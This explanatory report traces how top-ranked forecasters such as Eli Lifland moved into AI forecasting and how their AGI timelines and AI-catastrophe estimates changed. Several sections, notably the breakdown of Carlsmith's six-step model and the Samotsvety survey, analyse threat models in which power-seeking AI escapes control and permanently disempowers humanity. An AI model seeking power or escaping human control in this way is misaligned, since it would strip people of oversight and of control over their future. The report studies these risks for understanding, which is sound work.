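# Top-ranked forecasters who moved into full-time AI forecasting and how their risk estimates changed

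## Which forecasters moved into AI work, and what might explain their higher risk estimates?

In competitive forecasting, people assign probabilities to future events, and a platform scores them once the outcomes are known. The practice owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research found that some volunteers predicted world events with unusual and lasting accuracy. Good Judgment, the company that came out of that research, gives its most accurate forecasters the title of superforecaster, which they earn mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Other platforms publish leaderboards, and someone who places high on one is a ranked forecaster, with or without Good Judgment's title.

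Over the past few years, a handful of ranked forecasters have taken full-time jobs forecasting AI or working on its risks. Some of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe (extinction, or permanent loss of human control, caused by AI) in the tens of percent. Other good forecasters give far lower estimates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the worried group, all specialists, gave 20%. The researchers deliberately recruited sceptics, so 0.12% is not the view of superforecasters in general. The forecasters who moved into AI may know something the sceptics don't, may have taken on their new colleagues' opinions, or may have been more worried to begin with.

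### How a forecaster earns a rank

A platform can only score a question that resolves, meaning that someone can later tell whether the event happened. One of the main platforms in this report began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND counts 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions in the platform's archive.

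RAND ranked people by relative Brier score. A Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, added up over "yes" and "no", so lower is better. The relative score is the forecaster's score minus the median score. One real question on the platform was whether the chipmaker NVIDIA would acquire its rival Arm by March 31, 2022. The deal collapsed. A forecaster who had said 10% would score (0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02. If the median forecaster had said 30%, the median score would be 0.18, and the relative score would be −0.16. Had the deal gone through, the more confident forecast would have scored worse than the median, 1.62 against 0.98, for a relative score of 0.64. These forecasts are invented, but the size of the gain is realistic. RAND's *Eli Lifland* page lists a relative score of −0.188 on this question for Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

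Metaculus, another large platform, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome 90% gets ln 0.9, about −0.11, and one who gave it 1% gets −4.6, so this scale penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

A high rank on either kind of score is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0002 points to a Brier score and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000002, both tiny next to the 0.16 points from the Arm question. If all 298 of RAND's questions had concerned events with a true chance of 1%, about three would have happened, compared with probably none at 0.1%. That difference is barely enough to tell the two probabilities apart, and most of the real questions didn't concern such unlikely events. A leaderboard therefore can't show whether 0.12% or 2%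 is the better estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, and this limit applies to the sceptics' track records as much as anyone's.

The questions also cover short periods. Besides the Arm deal, Lifland's scored list includes whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 and whether China's forces would fire on a foreign vessel within six months. No forecast about the state of the world in 2100 has been scored, and a forecaster who correctly predicted human extinction would not be alive to receive credit.

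Rankings also reflect effort and luck. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland attributed his 9th place on Metaculus to trying to predict on nearly every question for about a year. On RAND's single-topic *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, the person in first place had forecast 21 questions, while those in third to seventh place had forecast only one each. Repeated success over several seasons is much better evidence of skill than a single placing, but even that success may not carry over to AI. Lifland reports that he came 70th of 146 in a 2022 tournament on AI progress, only slightly above average.

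### Who made the move

A person counts as a case here if they had a documented high rank in general forecasting and later took a full-time job in AI forecasting or AI risk. Many of the known ranks belong to members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland started with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. The group finished first among teams on Foretell and INFER in both 2020 and 2021, and its *Team achievements* lists the members' individual ranks with dates.

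| Forecaster | Record | Job | When | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 1st of all time on INFER (February 2024) | Researcher, AI Futures Project | Early 2024 | Yes |
| Peter Wildeford | Top 20 on Metaculus | Co-founder, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; now head of policy, AI Policy Network | In AI policy by 2025 | Yes |
| Tolga Bilge | Good Judgment superforecaster; 130th on RAND's platform | AI policy researcher, ControlAI | Between May 2023 and September 2025 | Borderline: the title, but no top rank |
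| Molly Hickman | 4th on INFER in 2021; top 3 of all time (January 2024) | Data analyst, Forecasting Research Institute | By May 2023 | Borderline: the institute studies forecasting in general |

Lifland said on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research, that he wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024. "Move" slightly overstates the change in his case, since he had already worked on the AI research assistant Elicit, according to the *Eli Lifland* profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Wildeford's background was further from AI. He worked as a data scientist and software engineer for five years before he co-founded the institute, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford* profile. Bilge was a mathematics student in May 2023, and by September 2025 he described himself online as a policy researcher at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building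 superintelligence. His 130th place comes from RAND's *Tolga Bilge* page. Hickman is also a co-author of the *Roots of Disagreement* study.

The two clear cases and two doubtful ones are a small share of the platform's thousands of forecasters. Some others near the top did not move into full-time AI forecasting. In May 2023, Yagudin, who had ranked 3rd of all time on INFER, was running a general research firm, and Sempere, who ranked 2nd, was an independent consultant. Other members of the group worked in finance and biosecurity.

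Daniel Kokotajlo, whom people often cite as the leading example of a forecaster alarmed by AI, had no tournament rank. His reputation rests on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI with surprising accuracy. That record is arguably more relevant to AI than a leaderboard rank. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, were not ranked forecasters either. *Introducing AI 2027* calls Lifland a superforecaster, but that seems to be wrong in the strict sense, since Samotsvety marks the members who hold Good Judgment's title and does not mark him.

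### What the percentages refer to

People often quote their p(doom), an informal name for their probability of an AI catastrophe, without a definition or a date. An exchange from June 2025 shows how much this matters. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, had cited the 0.12% figure as his strongest reason for thinking that humanity would be fine. Wildeford, who had taken part in the study behind that figure, replied under the post that his own p(doom) was 20–30%, but that his probability of literal extinction was below 5%.

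Wildeford's two figures are consistent because his "doom" also covers futures in which people survive, perhaps even comfortably, but no longer have power over what happens to them. Those futures must account for at least 15 percentage points of his 20–30%. He therefore looks like a moderate sceptic if his extinction figure is compared with someone else's p(doom), and like an alarmist if his p(doom) is compared with the study's 0.12%.

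He misremembered the study's question as being only about literal extinction. Another commenter pointed out that it also counted "unrecoverable collapse", meaning world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years. His main point still holds, because the question would not have counted a world in which AI rules over eight billion well-fed people.

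Extinction is the narrowest of the AI risks that forecasters estimate. A misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people did not intend permanently take power from humanity, may or may not kill everyone. "Any existential catastrophe from AI" is broader still, because it can include a human dictator who uses obedient AI to stay in power forever. Other estimates cover disasters humanity could recover from. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *#200*, the economist Ezra Karger explained that his team asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophic risk", which meant the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years.

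Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. In 2022 Samotsvety asked eleven of its members for the probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and got an aggregate of 25%. The same eleven gave 38% for any existential catastrophe from AI if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The question defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap machine substitutes for all human labor would. To get an unconditional figure to set beside the 25%, one has to multiply the 38% by the chance of AGI by 2070. The group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Its chance by 2070 presumably lies between those, which puts the probability that AGI is built by then and AI causes an existential catastrophe at roughly 12% to 28%.

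That multiplication is also why people confuse timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, with risk. Suppose someone thinks AGI would carry a 30% risk. If they raise their chance of AGI this century from 50% to 90%, their overall risk estimate rises from 15% to 27%, though they are no more pessimistic about AGI itself. A forecaster can also expect AGI soon and still estimate a low risk. Robins gave an 85% chance of AGI by 2040 but arrived at a chance of doom below 3%.

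### Own reasoning and deference

How Robins reached that position involves another distinction, between a person's independent impression, which is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, and their all-things-considered view, which is what they believe after adjusting for what other people think.

Robins, a blogger with no claim to a forecasting rank, published both. He worked through a chain of claims, such as whether AI would be aligned with human interests by default, and arrived at 30.63%. Then he marked the number down. He multiplied by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters disagreed with him, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments did not seem to be panicking. The result was 2.76%. (Strictly, such factors should multiply the odds and not the probability, which would give about 3.8%.)

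Most of the drop comes from deference, and the factor of 0.2 for superforecasters lowers the estimate more than the other two factors combined. If Robins had stopped trusting superforecasters on this subject alone, his own method would have raised his estimate to 13.8% without any change in his beliefs about AI. He later published a higher estimate in a follow-up post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

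Forecasters differ a lot on whose judgment to trust about AI risk. When Lifland published the Samotsvety estimates, he ranked the sources he would defer to, putting people with good judgment who had spent a great deal of time on AI risk first and superforecasters third. A forecaster's estimate may therefore rise after a job change because their own view changed or because they deferred to others, and forecasters usually don't say whether the estimate they give includes such deference.

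### Learning, absorption and selection

Learning here means changing an estimate because of new evidence or a better understanding of the arguments. If learning explains the high estimates, forecasters should be able to name and date what prompted their revisions, and reassuring news should sometimes lower their estimates. People outside the field who saw the same evidence should also revise in the same direction. In one small example, Robins lowered his probability that AI would be aligned by default from about 60% to 40%, and he named the two papers on misbehaving models that changed his mind.

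Absorption is a change in a forecaster's estimates caused by contact with people who hold a view, beyond what those people's opinions justify as evidence. Colleagues who have studied a question for years may well know something, so moving some way towards them is reasonable and doesn't count as absorption. If absorption explains the higher estimates, forecasters' estimates should drift towards whatever is normal in their new workplace, even in years when little happens in AI. People who read the same material without joining should mostly keep roughly the same estimates.

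If selection explains the gap, forecasters took AI jobs because they were already growing more concerned about AI. Their estimates should then be high, or climbing, before the job starts, with no particular jump afterwards. Selection can produce a large gap even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that, of 100 ranked forecasters, 80 put the risk at 1% and 20 put it at 20%. If ten of the worried forecasters and one of the others take jobs in AI risk, the average estimate is about 18% among those eleven and about 3% among the 89 who stay behind. An observer who meets only the eleven would conclude that good forecasters become alarmed when they look closely at AI.

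These explanations can all apply to the same person, as the early history of Samotsvety illustrates. Most members had read or at least skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Some members had joined through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and treats AI risk as a leading concern. A member who left those meetings more worried had heard new arguments among people who already took the danger seriously. If that worry then led the member to work on AI risk, selection would also help explain why forecasters who do such work give higher estimates.

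## How did Eli Lifland's estimates change between 2018 and 2026?

Eli Lifland has the most complete public record of the forecasters who moved into AI work. He has changed his forecast of when AGI will arrive about ten times since 2021, usually giving a reason. He has estimated the risk less often, and his most detailed risk estimates date from 2022. By then, more than a year before he began drafting *AI 2027*, he gave a 35% chance of misaligned AI takeover this century.

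### From a college class to a forecasting team

In spring 2018, one of Lifland's college classes assigned *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. He loved it and was excited by the idea of saving lives by earning money and giving it away. He went on to podcasts from 80,000 Hours and to books including *Superforecasting*, about Tetlock's research, and *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruism thus introduced him to competitive forecasting and the case for AI risk at about the same time.

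Lifland was slow to accept the case for AI risk. In the summer of 2019 he went to his first EA Global, the movement's main conference, and was surprised by how much attention people there gave AI. At least one attendee strongly criticized that focus, which left him hesitant. Over the next three years he grew "progressively more convinced", especially on a gut level, that it was reasonable to worry about high levels of AI risk. He told this story in 2022, in a comment under *My take on What We Owe the Future*, his critical review of a later book by MacAskill. He warned that his memory isn't great and parts of the story might be inaccurate.

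Lifland gave no probabilities for those years. His gut feeling strengthened over three years inside a movement, which is roughly what would happen if he were absorbing its views. But he was also reading a great deal while AI improved quickly, and that could explain the change too.

Lifland's first job was in engineering at Ought, the organization behind Elicit, where some of his work related to AI safety. He then helped found Sage, a forecasting startup, and worked on it full time while thinking about AI on the side. When he quit, he wrote a document called "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker" and set out to test whether he suited the work. He described these steps to the researcher Ozzie Gooen in an interview, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, recorded after the release of ChatGPT, probably around the end of 2022. He didn't give dates for the jobs, but the experiment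 must have started by 2022 because it led to a review he published that year.

By the time he wrote the document, Lifland was convinced that AI was the most important cause to work on. This is evidence for selection, since he held that view before he changed careers. But his estimate of the risk may not have been high at that point, because someone who cares a lot about future generations could rank AI first while putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

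Lifland forecast alongside these jobs. He became interested in 2020 because of the pandemic and became active on Metaculus. At weekends he met Yagudin and Sempere to discuss questions from Foretell and another platform, Good Judgment Open. Besides ranking first all-time on INFER, he won each of the platform's first two seasons, according to Samotsvety. The first of these wins is doubtful, because the same Samotsvety page lists the three founders as fifth, sixth and seventh that year. By September 2022 he had also placed first in one smaller tournament and second in another. His record was already strong when he published his main risk estimates.

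Lifland's early AGI forecasts were fairly conservative. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by 2060. This was close to the view of Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the funder Open Philanthropy. Lifland and his colleagues traced his forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from early 2026. He recalled there that in 2021, before he joined the field himself, he had discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought they were biased or selected toward short timelines.

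### The hesitations he listed in July 2022

In July 2022, Lifland listed the reasons he had hesitated to believe in high risk and short timelines, and sorted them by whether they should affect his estimates.

Lifland judged several of his reasons for resisting the idea that AI was the top problem to be unjustified. He liked being a contrarian, and agreeing with other effective altruists about AI felt boring. He wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason they would die young. He had joined the movement to save lives and cared about animals, so it made him a little sad to think that AI safety might matter much more. The bombastic style of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, put him off. As a competitor, he also disliked that someone who predicts doom can be embarrassed but never vindicated.

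He thought other reasons for doubt might be justified. People who work on AI risk disagree deeply about what will happen, and past predictions about technology have often been too aggressive. Many smart people aren't worried, and even their lack of interest in the arguments is some evidence against the risk. The prediction that either utopia or death will arrive within a lifetime also resembles a religious prophecy. He was also unsure how good the long-term future would be if humanity survived. He thought these doubts needed more research, but still concluded that AI was the biggest known existential risk by a substantial margin.

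Feelings about children or about Yudkowsky's prose are not evidence of what AI will do, so Lifland was right to discard them. But he was mainly looking for motives that had kept his estimate too low. A person whose friends and likely career are in AI risk also has motives to believe the risk is high, and he examined those much less.

Lifland had liked machine learning before he heard of effective altruism, so he found it a bit suspicious that the most important problem in the world turned out to involve it. He dropped this worry after noticing that he also distrusted people who feared AI without being experts, which meant he was finding a reason to doubt everybody. Doubting both groups for opposite reasons was inconsistent, but experts and novices could still both be biased. A reader made the same point, suggesting that both groups might be drawn to AI because it is cool, and Lifland added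 it to his post.

His timelines shortened in the same month. His median moved from about 2060 to about 2050, and his chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he attributed the change to his bad underestimate of AI's progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as well as to reflection on his own hesitations and the work of Daniel Kokotajlo. The MATH forecast is the clearest example of learning, because the results contradicted a prediction he had made. Kokotajlo began influencing him well before the two worked together.

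### Thirty-five percent in six steps

Lifland's risk estimates came out of his experiment in becoming an AI thinker. At Yagudin's suggestion, the two studied Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Three or four times a week for about six weeks, they read a section, wrote down their thoughts and argued about it for about an hour and a half, which came to around 30 hours of discussion. They then discussed other people's reviews of the report.

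Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe into six steps. Each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole path. *AI Probability Trees*, a short summary of Carlsmith's report, lists his original numbers, which he no longer fully endorses. Lifland estimated the six probabilities twice, with different deadlines.

| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
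|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands the world and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 90% |
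| 5. They permanently disempower all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** | **35%** |

The 2070 figures come from Lifland's *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2022). He gave the 2100 figures around the beginning of September 2022 in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, and they work out as follows:

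0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

Lifland's total rose by five points between the two reviews because of the later deadline, not because he had become more worried. He raised his probability for the first step from 65% to 80% because AI developers would have thirty more years, lowered the one for the incentives step slightly, and left the other four unchanged.

The table also shows that Lifland's estimate was about six times Carlsmith's mainly because of steps 3 and 5, where they differed most. If Lifland had used Carlsmith's 40% for both steps, his estimate for 2100 would have been 9%. Timelines don't explain the gap, since both gave 65% for the first step.

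For step 3, he argued that it is very hard to control an agent much more capable than yourself, and he liked the analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run the child's company. He had little hope for existing methods and mainly hoped that weaker AI systems could help with the research. For step 5, he thought that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to take over. He allowed that a huge early accident might alert people to the danger, or that humanity might prove very hard to kill.

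Neither argument rests on an experiment or a forecast that can be scored, so they count as learning only if they are good arguments. The argument for step 5 also closely matches one from Nate Soares, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute. Soares's review of the report gave a risk above 77%, and Kokotajlo's gave 65%. Lifland read all the reviews and found these two the most compelling.

They were the only two of the twelve reviewers to give a higher figure than Lifland. The median estimate excluding his was 2%. Lifland later told Gooen that the review by Ben Garfinkel, who put the risk at 0.4%, was among the three most helpful, but he found Carlsmith's replies to Garfinkel more convincing. An outsider can't easily tell whether he recognized the best arguments or was most receptive to those that fitted what he was coming to believe. It seems clear that he wasn't averaging the opinions around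 him, because that would have given a much lower number.

In his review, Lifland argued that Carlsmith's six-step format makes people's estimates too low. The steps encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system will cause a disaster, but to be safe, humanity has to reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding the mistake, all ten avoid it only 60% of the time. He also thought that people avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident, which lowers the final estimate further when six steps are multiplied together. A reader who gives every step 90% ends up with 53%.

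Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters. He objected to framing the question around reaching a good future, because that would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that including these would make the project harder. He estimated about a 35–40% chance of any AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070, including through paths outside the six steps.

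Lifland first published his figure for 2100 as 40%, but he had multiplied the six numbers wrongly. When he noticed, he changed the total to 35% and left the six numbers as they were. He could easily have raised one or two of them to keep the 40%, so the correction is a small sign that he had built the estimate from its parts.

Lifland's 35% was still a rough estimate, and he said that further reflection and discussion could leave him anywhere between 10% and 90%. The low end is near the view of Carlsmith, who had by then raised his own estimate from 5% to more than 10%, and the high end is above the minimum Soares gave. Lifland described the 35% as his independent impression, and he kept to it while noting that many people he respected had lower estimates and some had much higher ones. He had also adjusted his view somewhat because his fellow forecasters at Samotsvety were less sceptical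 about the report than he had expected.

In his book, MacAskill put the chance of misaligned takeover this century at about 3%, which Lifland thought was too low. They disagreed partly about timing. Lifland gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and he worked out from an endnote that MacAskill gave roughly 33%. Dividing each person's risk estimate by his chance of transformative AI gives the risk if it arrives, which is about 44% for Lifland and 9% for MacAskill. Even if they had agreed on timing, Lifland's estimate would still have been almost five times MacAskill's.

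In the interview with Gooen, Lifland gave a figure of "maybe like 35% or 40% now" for misalignment alone. He was comparing it with the 30% from his review, so he probably still had 2070 in mind. That would be a rise of 5 to 10 points in less than a year. He gave no reason for it and said he hadn't thought much about the specific numbers.

### Timelines at the AI Futures Project

Lifland began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. He said on AXRP that Kokotajlo helped a bit, and Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Near the end, Lifland focused on forecasting when advanced AI would arrive and how quickly it would then improve. The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began, while Lifland's median was 2038.

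The table follows his median from 2021, using the AI Futures Project's history up to January 2026.

| Date | Median year | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Agreed roughly with Karnofsky and discounted people in AI as selected for short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on benchmarks; reflected on his hesitations; Kokotajlo's work |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Has forgotten exactly; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps the shorter timelines of the researcher Ajeya Cotra |
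| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Has forgotten; at least partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | An early version of the team's model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better than expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
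| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods, including estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers |

The 2021 and 2022 figures were for transformative AI and the later ones are for AGI, so they are not exactly comparable. Even so, his median clearly fell a long way, by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. It had already fallen by 22 years when he began the scenario, so most of the change came before he took up full-time AI forecasting.

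His explanations are weakest for the changes between July 2022 and mid-2024, because he no longer remembers exactly why he made them. Those changes moved his median from 2050 to 2035, a little over half of the total fall. When he tried to reconstruct his reasons in early 2026, he said the drop to 2038 was "probably" due to GPT-4, which is plausible because GPT-4 came out in that period and was a large improvement.

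Lifland recalled that his mid-2024 change came at least in part from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines", which is the closest he came to saying that he had absorbed the views of people around him. Three years earlier, he had discounted short timelines among AI people as a selection effect. By 2024 he was working with such people, and his forecast moved toward theirs. He may have been right both times, and he didn't say whether his colleagues' evidence or only their opinions moved him. The change shifted his forecast for the date of AGI by only three years and didn't concern its danger.

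Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 throughout 2024 and had moved to 2028 by April 2025, while Lifland's moved from 2038 to 2031. The gap between them shrank from eleven years to three, mostly because Lifland's estimate changed. This is consistent with Lifland having absorbed Kokotajlo's views, but also with Kokotajlo having been closer to the truth.

In April 2025, Lifland's team's model forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, but his own median was 2030. He expected that milestone about a year before AGI. His later date allowed for the possibility that the model was flawed or missing something, and several other forecasting methods pointed to later dates.

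Peter Johnson, an outside critic, pointed out problems that led Lifland to find errors in the model. Another critic, who writes as titotal, published a long critique. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points, which the team used to adjust the model, but he thought the piece was too dismissive of this kind of work. He gave corrections to the model as one reason for moving his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, so outside criticism seems to have affected his forecasts too. By November his median was back at 2035.

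In January 2026 he again disagreed with the team's new model, expecting AI to automate coding about a year and a half later than it predicted but AGI to arrive a year and a half sooner. The model left out the chance that AI would speed up computer hardware research and the wider economy, and he thought this made its later stages too slow.

Lifland then moved his median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026). An Automated Coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He also moved his AGI median about a year and a half earlier, which would put it around mid-2033. The main evidence was the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Lifland lowered his estimate of how long that length takes to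 double from five and a half months to four and a half.

By August the team's timelines were slightly shorter again. The team also began to assume in its forecasts that AI would progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown, so the August figures aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

A two-year shift in his median is small compared with his uncertainty, which spans more than ten years. Before the April update, he told AXRP that he gave roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 and about a 25% chance that it would take until the late 2030s or longer. Headlines about the shift can make it sound like a reversal.

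### His risk estimates after 2022

The table of medians doesn't cover risk, and the detailed record after the interview with Gooen is about timelines. The datable rise in Lifland's risk estimate came before the AI Futures Project. He gave 30% and then 35% in 2022, and 35–40% probably around the end of that year. The first draft of *AI 2027* dates from January 2024, so full-time AI forecasting can't have caused these earlier estimates. The AI-risk community might have influenced them, because by 2022 he had been involved in effective altruism for four years and had already worked at Ought.

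Lifland's shorter timelines aren't enough to work out how much his risk estimate has risen since. If he became certain that capable AI would arrive by 2100 and changed nothing else in the six steps, his estimate would rise from 35% to 44%. AGI in the 2030s would also leave less time for safety research, which could raise his probability for step 3 by an unknown amount.

On AXRP in 2026, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI able to kill all humans would do so at less than 50%. He reasoned that keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, and that it might care about them slightly. In 2022 he had expected more than 90% of misaligned takeovers to cause extinction or to be about as bad by destroying humanity's potential. As with Wildeford's two figures, these statements are compatible, because people may survive a takeover that is about as bad as extinction. But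 reading his 35% as the chance that everybody dies would at least double the figure he would now give, unless his estimate of takeover has risen.

Writing *AI 2027* may also have made Lifland more pessimistic. He and his colleagues wanted to include an ending in which humanity slows AI down and things go well. They struggled to write a realistic version that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, because rivalry between the US and China left too little time. The ending they published depends on a short pause being enough. Lifland called the attempt a valuable exercise but didn't say whether it had changed his estimate of the risk.

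## Did forecasters from outside effective altruism also give high estimates?

They did, although their estimates were lower. Samotsvety's 25% estimate of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 came from Lifland's September 2022 survey of eleven members, including himself. The five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining gave a combined estimate of 14%.

Lifland had been in effective altruism for four years when he reached his 35% estimate, so the outsiders' answers are better evidence of what a good forecaster concludes without that background. But there were only five of them, and most of the group had discussed AI risk together before they answered.

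### Who answered the 2022 survey

The survey grew out of a remark in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, where Lifland wrote that almost all the group's members seemed to give at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Wildeford asked in the comments whether the group would share its numbers. The FTX Foundation, then a large funder of work on AI risk, separately asked for three forecasts about AGI. Lifland sent the group a survey with five questions, including those three.

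The group had mostly recruited people with very accurate records and sensible comments on Good Judgment Open, plus a few from INFER and Metaculus. Lifland said it applied no ideological test, though some strong forecasters joined through social connections.

Samotsvety marks four of the eleven forecasters as superforecasters. One of them, Jared Leibowich, came first out of 7,000 people in a 2021 competition on current events, and another, Juan Cambeiro, won a tournament on COVID-19 run by a US intelligence research agency. The eleven also included a finance professional, a business student and a doctoral student in machine learning. About five members of the group had some expertise in AI. Lifland didn't say which respondents were the outsiders.

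Bilge and Hickman answered the survey too, Bilge before he worked at ControlAI, but Samotsvety didn't publish individual answers.

### How Lifland combined the answers

For each question, Lifland dropped the single lowest and single highest answer and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25. If five people answered 3%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 91.5%, dropping the two extremes would leave odds of 0.11, 0.25 and 0.67. The cube root of their product is about 0.26, or a probability of 21%. A plain average of all five answers would be 33%, because the 91.5% answer raises it.

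Samotsvety published results for all eleven forecasters and for the five from outside effective altruism. The column for the other six is approximate and calculated from those results.

| Question | All 11 | 5 outsiders | Other 6 (approximate) | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 38% | 3–91.5% |
| Any existential catastrophe from AI, if someone builds AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 53% | 4–98% |
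| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 76% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 38% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 69% | 45–80% |

For the questions about takeover and transformative AI, people were asked to assume that no other catastrophe happens before such AI arrives. The two questions about AGI dates did not include this assumption.

The approximation ignores the dropped answers. Without them, the logarithm of the group's odds is just an average over eleven people, and subtracting the outsiders leaves the other six. For takeover, 25% is odds of 0.333 and 14% is odds of 0.163, so the average for the six is

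(11 × ln 0.333 − 5 × ln 0.163) ÷ 6 ≈ −0.50

This corresponds to odds of about 0.61, or a probability of 38%. Lifland's estimate was close to that, so his answer alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

The trimming could matter a lot, however. If Lifland also dropped the highest and lowest answers among the five outsiders, as he seems to have done, their 14% is the average of only three people's answers. If the person who gave 91.5% was an outsider and the other four outsiders all gave 14%, both groups would average about 27% with nobody dropped. If instead one outsider gave 3% and the other four gave 14%, the outsiders would average about 10% and the other six people about 49%. Both cases fit the published numbers. The truth is probably somewhere between them, so the outsiders were probably less worried, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

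### The outsiders disagreed about danger more than timing

The outsiders gave transformative AI by 2100 an 86% chance, compared with 81% for the whole group, and their estimate for AGI by 2100 was also slightly higher. Doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive this century therefore don't explain their lower risk estimates.

Dividing the chance of takeover by the chance of transformative AI gives about 16% for the outsiders and 50% for the other six. The question that assumed AGI by 2070 measured this conditional risk more directly, and the outsiders' figure was again less than half that of the other six, 23% against roughly 53%.

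The outsiders expected AGI somewhat later, which might explain a little of the difference in risk estimates. They gave it a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years, compared with about 38% for the other six.

The outside forecasters had no time to write up their reasoning, so nobody can check whether they rejected an argument, gave it less weight or just felt less sure of the whole subject. They may have doubted the two steps where Lifland and Carlsmith differed most, which were the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance that a serious failure becomes a permanent takeover.

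### What the answers of five people can show

The survey is good evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that only people from effective altruism give AI takeover more than a tiny chance. The outsiders' 14% is more than a hundred times the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, and the two questions don't differ enough to explain a gap that large. The 14% is also not far from some newer expert estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid, though only 2% if it is slow.

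The survey is much weaker evidence about absorption, because Lifland sorted people by how engaged they had been with effective altruism before joining Samotsvety. Several had become more involved since then. One of the five had already agreed with the movement's ideas without taking part in it. By September 2022 these people were outsiders only by background, and their colleagues may already have influenced their estimates.

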